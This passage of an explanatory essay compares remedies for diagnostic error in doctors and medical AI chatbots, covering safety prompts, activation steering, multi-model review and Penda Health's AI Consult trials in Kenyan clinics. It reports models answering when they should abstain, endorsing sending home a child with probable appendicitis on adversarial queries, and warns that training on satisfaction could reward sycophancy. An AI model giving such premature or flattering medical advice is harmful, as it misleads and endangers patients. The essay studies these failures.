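Many remedies for biased thinking assume that fast thinking causes the errors and slow thinking can catch them. The simplest is to teach doctors about the biases. Mithoowani, Toma and colleagues explain in *To Err is Human* (2017) that this is only a first stage, because doctors must then learn how to counter the bias and keep doing so over the long term. They found a lack of evidence for many of the proposed strategies. Telling people to reason slowly, or giving them a chance to review their diagnoses, reduced errors little or not at all.

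Cognitive forcing goes further by giving the doctor a rule to apply to each case. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested one such tool in a randomised trial. Medical professionals from the UK, Ireland and North America solved written cases designed to induce biases, and those who had the tool made about as many errors as those who didn't.

Deliberate reflection is more demanding. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* sets out the steps, which Ruth's doctor could follow on paper. The doctor writes down the first diagnosis, asthma, and lists the findings that support it (breathlessness and a history of asthma) and those that count against it (stabbing pain on breathing in). Next, the doctor lists any findings that asthma should have caused but that are absent, such as a wheeze, and repeats the exercise for a clot and other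 alternatives.

The evidence for reflection is better, though mixed. *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly, 2016) reviewed earlier studies and reported consistent benefits from guided reflection and cognitive forcing. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) tested 186 students, who diagnosed invented cases by first impression or after a short or long reflection. Neither length of reflection improved accuracy, perhaps because students don't know the alternative diagnoses they need to reflect on.

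In a smaller experiment described by Mithoowani and colleagues, 36 residents studied some cases and then diagnosed new ones, some of which looked similar to the earlier cases but had a different cause. The second-year residents did worse on these lookalikes, and reflection then improved their accuracy. Reflection seems to help most in difficult cases, which makes sense, because a first impression of an easy case is usually right. But a doctor can't always tell which cases are difficult, and Ruth's looked easy.

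Checklists have a similar record. Mithoowani and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a checklist did not significantly reduce errors except in a small subgroup of emergency patients, and that exception may be due to chance. Two studies of doctors reading heart tracings did find a benefit. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* reports an experiment in which lists of possible diagnoses helped in some cases and not in others, perhaps partly because a list can only remind the doctor of diseases that are on it.

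Staal, Hooftman and Gunput (2022) combined 26 studies of such reasoning tools in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* and estimated a small improvement in accuracy. A prompt that made a model slightly more accurate would therefore work about as well as the clinical remedy it copies.

### Telling a model to be careful

The easiest counterpart to implement is an instruction in the prompt. Handler and colleagues measured premature closure in five models with an ordinary prompt, then repeated the tests with a safety prompt. In it, they instructed the models to abstain when uncertain, ask when context was missing, send urgent cases for care and refuse unsafe requests. The table shows how often the models still answered when they shouldn't have.

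| Model, with the safety prompt | MedQA | AfriMed-QA | HealthBench | Adversarial queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 47% | 16% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 65% | 66% | 19% | 51% |
| Grok 3 | 29% | 34% | 16% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 45% | 28% | 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53% | 48% | 38% | 82% |

On the exam questions whose correct option had been removed, the average rate fell from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most, from 75% to 29% on MedQA, but it also got fewer of the intact questions right. The other four models' accuracy on intact questions fell by only about one percentage point. This is encouraging, because a prompt that only made models abstain more often would also have made them miss many intact questions.

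The gains in conversation were smaller, at 4 to 8 points on HealthBench. The models held back no more often than before in conversations that already had enough context, so the gains didn't come from holding back everywhere. Some models improved more on urgent questions, where Grok 3's failure rate fell from 19.6% to 6.1% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 12.3% to 4.5%.

A better score doesn't always mean the model fixed the original fault. Grok 3's score for its reply to the patient with hand tremors rose from 0.08 to 0.75 with the safety prompt. The new reply briefly mentioned possible causes, advised seeing a healthcare provider, and explained when to seek emergency care. This is good safety netting, but by Handler and colleagues' account, the model still didn't ask which drugs the patient took.

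The failure rate on the adversarial queries fell by 9 to 20 points, but every model still failed more than half of them. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed sending home the child with probable appendicitis under both prompts. The safety prompt combined four instructions, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to warning doctors about bias. They gave three older models (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B) problems containing a trigger for a bias, with and without an added instruction, such as to think carefully and rely only on objective facts.

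The instruction's effect depended on the type of bias. When answering opinion questions, the models picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with about 37% expected by chance. The instruction improved a measure of robustness to option order by 40.5%. For biases of judgement, which include anchoring and the neglect of base rates, accuracy fell by 4.4%. These figures are averages over several biases, so they don't show that anchoring got worse. But they suggest that a warning works better against a superficial habit, such as picking the first option, than against errors in weighing evidence.

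Developers can also intervene inside a model, a remedy with no equivalent for doctors. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Huang and colleagues recorded these numbers for prompts that encouraged a bias and for prompts that discouraged it, and took the average difference, v. They then subtracted αv from one layer's numbers as the model answered, where α sets the strength of the correction.

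This method, called activation steering, reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%. Llama kept nearly all of its ability on 25 other tests, but Qwen lost 19 percentage points when the researchers steered it away from biases of judgement, which would be far too large a loss in a medical adviser. Steering in random directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. Most of the benefit may therefore come from disturbing the model's usual response rather than from removing a bias. The method also needs access to a model's internal workings, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as GPT or Claude.

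Neither experiment asked a model to list the evidence for and against each diagnosis, which seems to be the part of deliberate reflection that helps doctors. A model's reasoning mode isn't a reliable substitute. It made GPT-5 harder to mislead, but in another test it led models to answer before they had enough evidence.

### Second opinions

Another adviser can notice what the first one missed. Mithoowani and colleagues describe a simulation in which teams of doctors worked on an ambiguous case. Teams were less prone to confirmation bias when members explained the reasoning behind their inferences, and when they thought aloud so that colleagues could correct them. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that pooling clinicians' judgements improves their performance.

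Software has offered doctors a simpler kind of second opinion for years. Mithoowani and colleagues report that, in one experiment with GPs and simulated patients, diagnoses were 1.31 times more likely to be correct when software listed possible diagnoses before the GP evaluated the patient. But people also seem to defer more to a machine's wrong advice when they see it first.

The 2025 version of NOHARM tested second opinions among models. One model, the Advisor, wrote recommendations for each case. One or two more models, called Guardians, then received the case and everything written so far and revised the advice to make it less harmful. Wu and colleagues scored the final advice for safety from 0 to 100, with larger deductions for more severe errors. The best single model scored 69.5.

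Among the five best performers of each kind, teams of three scored 8.0 points higher than single models (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 12.1) and 4.9 points higher than pairs. This comparison probably favours the teams. The study covered 176 configurations, only about 31 of which were single models, so the combinations had more chances to produce five exceptional scores. But combinations also did better in a broader comparison, with 5.9 times a single model's odds of reaching the top quarter for safety.

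Mixed teams did better than uniform ones. Wu and colleagues gave each team of three a diversity score, from 1 for three copies of one model to 3 for three models from three companies. Each additional point of diversity was associated with a safety score about 5 points higher. The most successful team used Llama 4 Scout first, then Gemini 2.5 Pro, then LiSA 1.0, a tool that searches medical sources.

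Diversity may not fully explain why the mixed teams did better, since a mixed team is also more likely to include at least one strong reviewer, which three copies of a weak model lack. The researchers could separate the effects of diversity and individual ability by comparing mixed and uniform teams whose members score equally well alone. The mixed teams also did better on a measure that penalizes recommendations of doubtful value, so they weren't simply recommending everything.

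Errors that the models share limit how much any team can gain. Suppose three advisers are each right in 80% of cases and take a majority vote. If they err independently, the majority will be right in about 90% of cases. If half of each adviser's errors are shared by all three and the rest are independent, the majority will be right in about 87%. If they always err together, it will be right in 80%, the same as a single adviser.

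When Handler and colleagues tested models with the safety prompt, Grok 3 failed 76% of the adversarial queries and DeepSeek R1 failed 82%, so the two must share failures on at least 58% of them. Having one model check the other would leave most of either model's failures in place unless the reviewer's instructions did more than the safety prompt did.

The design of a review can create shared errors too. NOHARM's Guardians were given the earlier advice before they gave their own, and models tend to copy opinions in their prompts. It might be safer for the second model to answer before it is shown the first model's advice, and then compare the two. Both models would also work from the same conversation. If Ruth's chatbot never asked about surgery, a second model won't have information about her knee, although it may detect that the question is missing.

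### An AI reviewer in Kenyan clinics

An AI reviewer can also check a human's work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool built by Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Each time a clinician finishes a section of the patient's record, such as the history or the diagnosis, GPT-4o reviews the record so far and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, and yellow offers advice that the clinician can ignore. Red opens a message that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still makes the decision.

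Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of its clinicians at 15 clinics, and the study covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Independent doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows the results for March and April, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

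| Type of error | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History taking | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) | 11 |
| Tests | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) | 14 |

The largest reduction was in history-taking errors, though models do badly at history taking when they have to ask the questions. Recognising that a record lacks a fact may be easier than conducting an interview. But the raters saw only the records, so a clinician who had always asked about surgery and now wrote down the answer would seem to have improved. The reduction in testing errors was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics.

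Pairs of raters agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error (kappas from 0.22 to 0.29). Such random disagreement would usually make a real effect harder to detect rather than produce a false one. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, which is a reason to want independent confirmation.

Most of the tool's effects grew after Penda persuaded clinicians to use it. In the first month, history-taking errors fell by 16.7% and testing errors by 13.8%, but the reductions in diagnostic errors (6.4%) and treatment errors (4.3%) could easily be due to chance. About 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then made the tool faster, appointed colleagues as coaches, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of unresolved alerts fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and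 stayed at about 40% among the others.

The raters found diagnostic errors in 46.2% of visits that ended with a red signal for diagnosis and in 20.5% of those that ended with a green one. The signals were informative, but a clinician who treated green as proof of a correct diagnosis would be wrong about one time in five by the raters' standard.

The evidence that the tool made patients healthier is much weaker than the evidence that it reduced errors in the record. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not significant, and more than 60% of patients didn't respond.

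A trial designed mainly to measure patients' health began a few days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports that the trial randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and followed 9,691 patients enrolled between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower with the tool, but not significantly (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

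The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, so the trial gives little reason to expect a large benefit, but it doesn't rule out a small one. Treatment rarely failed in either group, and the researchers' interval runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Officers in the comparison group may also have kept some of what they learned from the tool if they had used it in the earlier study.

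The quality of the records improved again. Reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and the treatment plan (1.71) appropriate when the clinician had the tool. But the tool didn't change how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure, so the better written plans may not have changed the care many patients received.

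Experts also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6%. The clinicians often left good advice unused, so automation bias was evidently not the main problem here.

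For a chatbot, the closest counterpart is a second model that checks each reply before the person sees it, as NOHARM's Guardians did. This check wouldn't depend on a busy clinician accepting its alerts, because the software could hold back a reply until the first model addressed the problem. But then no clinician could reject the roughly 4% of alerts that are wrong.

### Asking better questions

Structured history taking gives the adviser a fixed set of questions for each complaint, so the adviser doesn't have to remember the important ones. Penda tried something similar in 2019 and 2020, before it used language models, by building decision trees into its records system, with reminders for some common conditions. Korom and colleagues report that adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year, though Penda was making other improvements at the same time.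 Clinicians' histories still had serious gaps, because the reminders covered so few conditions.

A language model could follow a checklist of facts to gather for any complaint. For breathlessness, it might have to check for recent surgery, long journeys, leg swelling and hormonal contraceptive use before reassuring the user. AMIE, Google's interviewing system, kept a similar list of missing facts, but it is unclear how much the list helped.

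The best evidence comes from unemployment benefits, where Afane and colleagues' step-by-step procedure identified about twice as many incomplete cases as a detailed prompt for the same model. The task only required detecting that a fact was missing, not getting it from a worried person who might misunderstand the question.

A list can also be too long. In early tests, AI Consult produced so many red alerts about missing history that Penda relaxed the threshold, even though the missing items weren't unreasonable to ask for. If a chatbot asked Ruth 30 questions, she might give up before it reached the one about surgery. The questions should probably start with the dangerous possibilities, and a tester could measure both how many facts the model obtains and how many people give up before the end.

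### Safety netting

Safety netting is meant to limit the harm from a wrong diagnosis rather than prevent the error. In the first Penda study, clinicians with AI Consult left out patient education and a follow-up plan less often. This suggests that a reviewer can increase safety netting in consultations. It doesn't show that patients came back sooner when they got worse, and neither Penda study isolated the effect of safety-netting instructions.

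Research on models has the same gap. The test of chatbots for late-life depression checked whether each answer included complete safety netting, but not whether a real person would remember and follow it three days later. For now, the main argument for safety netting is that it's easy to add. Telling Ruth to call an ambulance if she faints or coughs up blood takes one sentence, and it could save her if the model is wrong about asthma. The sentence mustn't replace more urgent advice, though, since Ruth should go to hospital before either happens.

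### Learning from outcomes and reports

Feedback is among the remedies with the strongest clinical evidence. Mithoowani and colleagues cite a review of 118 randomised trials, which found that feedback improved professional practice in general and worked best when it was explicit and came soon after the decision. In another study they describe, diagnostic errors fell significantly after doctors received feedback on how well they had recognised bleeding around the brain.

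*Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* reports that a continuing education programme between physicians and neurosurgeons reduced errors by 77%. This appears to be the same study. If so, the doctors received teaching as well as feedback, so the reduction can't be credited to feedback alone.

Doctors often don't learn how their patients fared. In one recent attempt to change this, radiology residents recorded uncertain cases each week, found out what happened to the patients, and discussed some of the cases with colleagues. According to UCSF CODEX's *CODEX Digest* (2026), the project assessed whether this was practical and what the residents thought of it. It shows that such feedback can fit into a working week, but not that it makes diagnoses more accurate.

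AI Consult gave its clinicians a faster kind of feedback. During the first study, the share of visits with a red first review in any section fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 45% to 50% among the others. The clinicians with the tool seem to have learned to avoid some errors before any alert appeared. However, they learned from the tool's judgement of the record, not from what happened to the patient, so they could also have learned any mistakes the tool made consistently.

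A language model doesn't normally learn from a conversation after it ends, so its developer has to collect the outcomes and use them to retrain the model or change its instructions. A company could ask people a week later whether they had seen a doctor and what the doctor found, much as Penda phones its patients. Many wouldn't answer, and those who had become seriously ill might be the least likely to.

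Asking whether people liked the advice would be easier but much less useful. In the later Penda trial, patients were equally satisfied whether or not their clinician had the tool, even though reviewers judged the diagnoses and plans better with it. Training a model on satisfaction could also reward sycophancy. Ruth may well rate a chatbot highly for agreeing that it's only her asthma, since she would rate it before finding out about the clot.

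Error reporting can find problems that routine follow-up misses. Since 2020, any member of Penda's staff has been able to report harm to a patient or a near miss, and a clinical team reviews every report. During the first study, these reviews found no case in which AI Consult's advice had actively caused harm. The software also ran silently for clinicians without the tool and logged the alerts it would have shown, so the researchers could check whether an alert would have prevented each problem those clinicians reported.

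Patients can report errors that clinicians don't see. The *CODEX Digest* describes a 2026 British study in which people who had bleeding around the brain explained why they were diagnosed late. Their interviews revealed information that reviews of their medical records had missed. Reports from chatbot users could be just as valuable, because the transcript ends before the harm occurs.

A report of a model's error may be more useful than a report of a doctor's. If Ruth's hospital told the developer about the missed clot, the developer could replay her messages hundreds of times, find out how often the error recurs, and check that a correction works without causing new errors. The correction would reach every user at once, whereas a hospital has to retrain its doctors one by one. However, the developer couldn't tell from such reports how common the error is among users, because most people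 who get bad advice never find out.

### Matching remedies to errors

The table rates the evidence for each remedy separately in clinics and in language models. The ratings are judgements. A "weak" rating means the studies leave the effect uncertain, not that they show the remedy to be useless.

| Remedy | Errors it targets | Evidence in clinics | Evidence for language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about bias, or instructions to slow down | Anchoring, framing effects, premature closure | Moderate evidence of little or no effect | Weak: helped with the order of options but not with judgement |
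| Cognitive forcing and checklists | Premature closure, search satisficing | Moderate evidence of a small benefit, with several null results | Moderate: a safety prompt helped all five models, but many failures remained |
| Deliberate reflection | Anchoring, premature closure | Moderate, mainly for difficult cases | Weak: neither prompting experiment tested its main steps |
| Second opinions | Errors of omission and commission | Weak to moderate | Moderate: mixed teams gave safer advice, but shared errors limit the gain |
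| AI review of a clinician's records | Missing data, wrong diagnosis, poor treatment plans | Moderate for fewer errors in the record, weak for healthier patients | The counterpart is a second opinion from another model |
| Structured history taking | Missing data | Weak: one network, with other changes at the same time | Moderate for benefits claims, weak for medicine |
| Safety netting | Under-triage, failed follow-up | Weak: a reviewer made follow-up plans more common, with unknown effects on patients | Weak: tests count the instructions but not what people do with them |
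| Outcome feedback | Any error that the adviser tends to repeat | Strong for professional practice in general, weaker for diagnosis | Weak: developers seldom know the outcome |
| Error reporting | Repeated errors, failed follow-up | Weak: it finds errors, but its effect on error rates is uncertain | Weak: replaying a reported case is practical, but its benefit is unmeasured |
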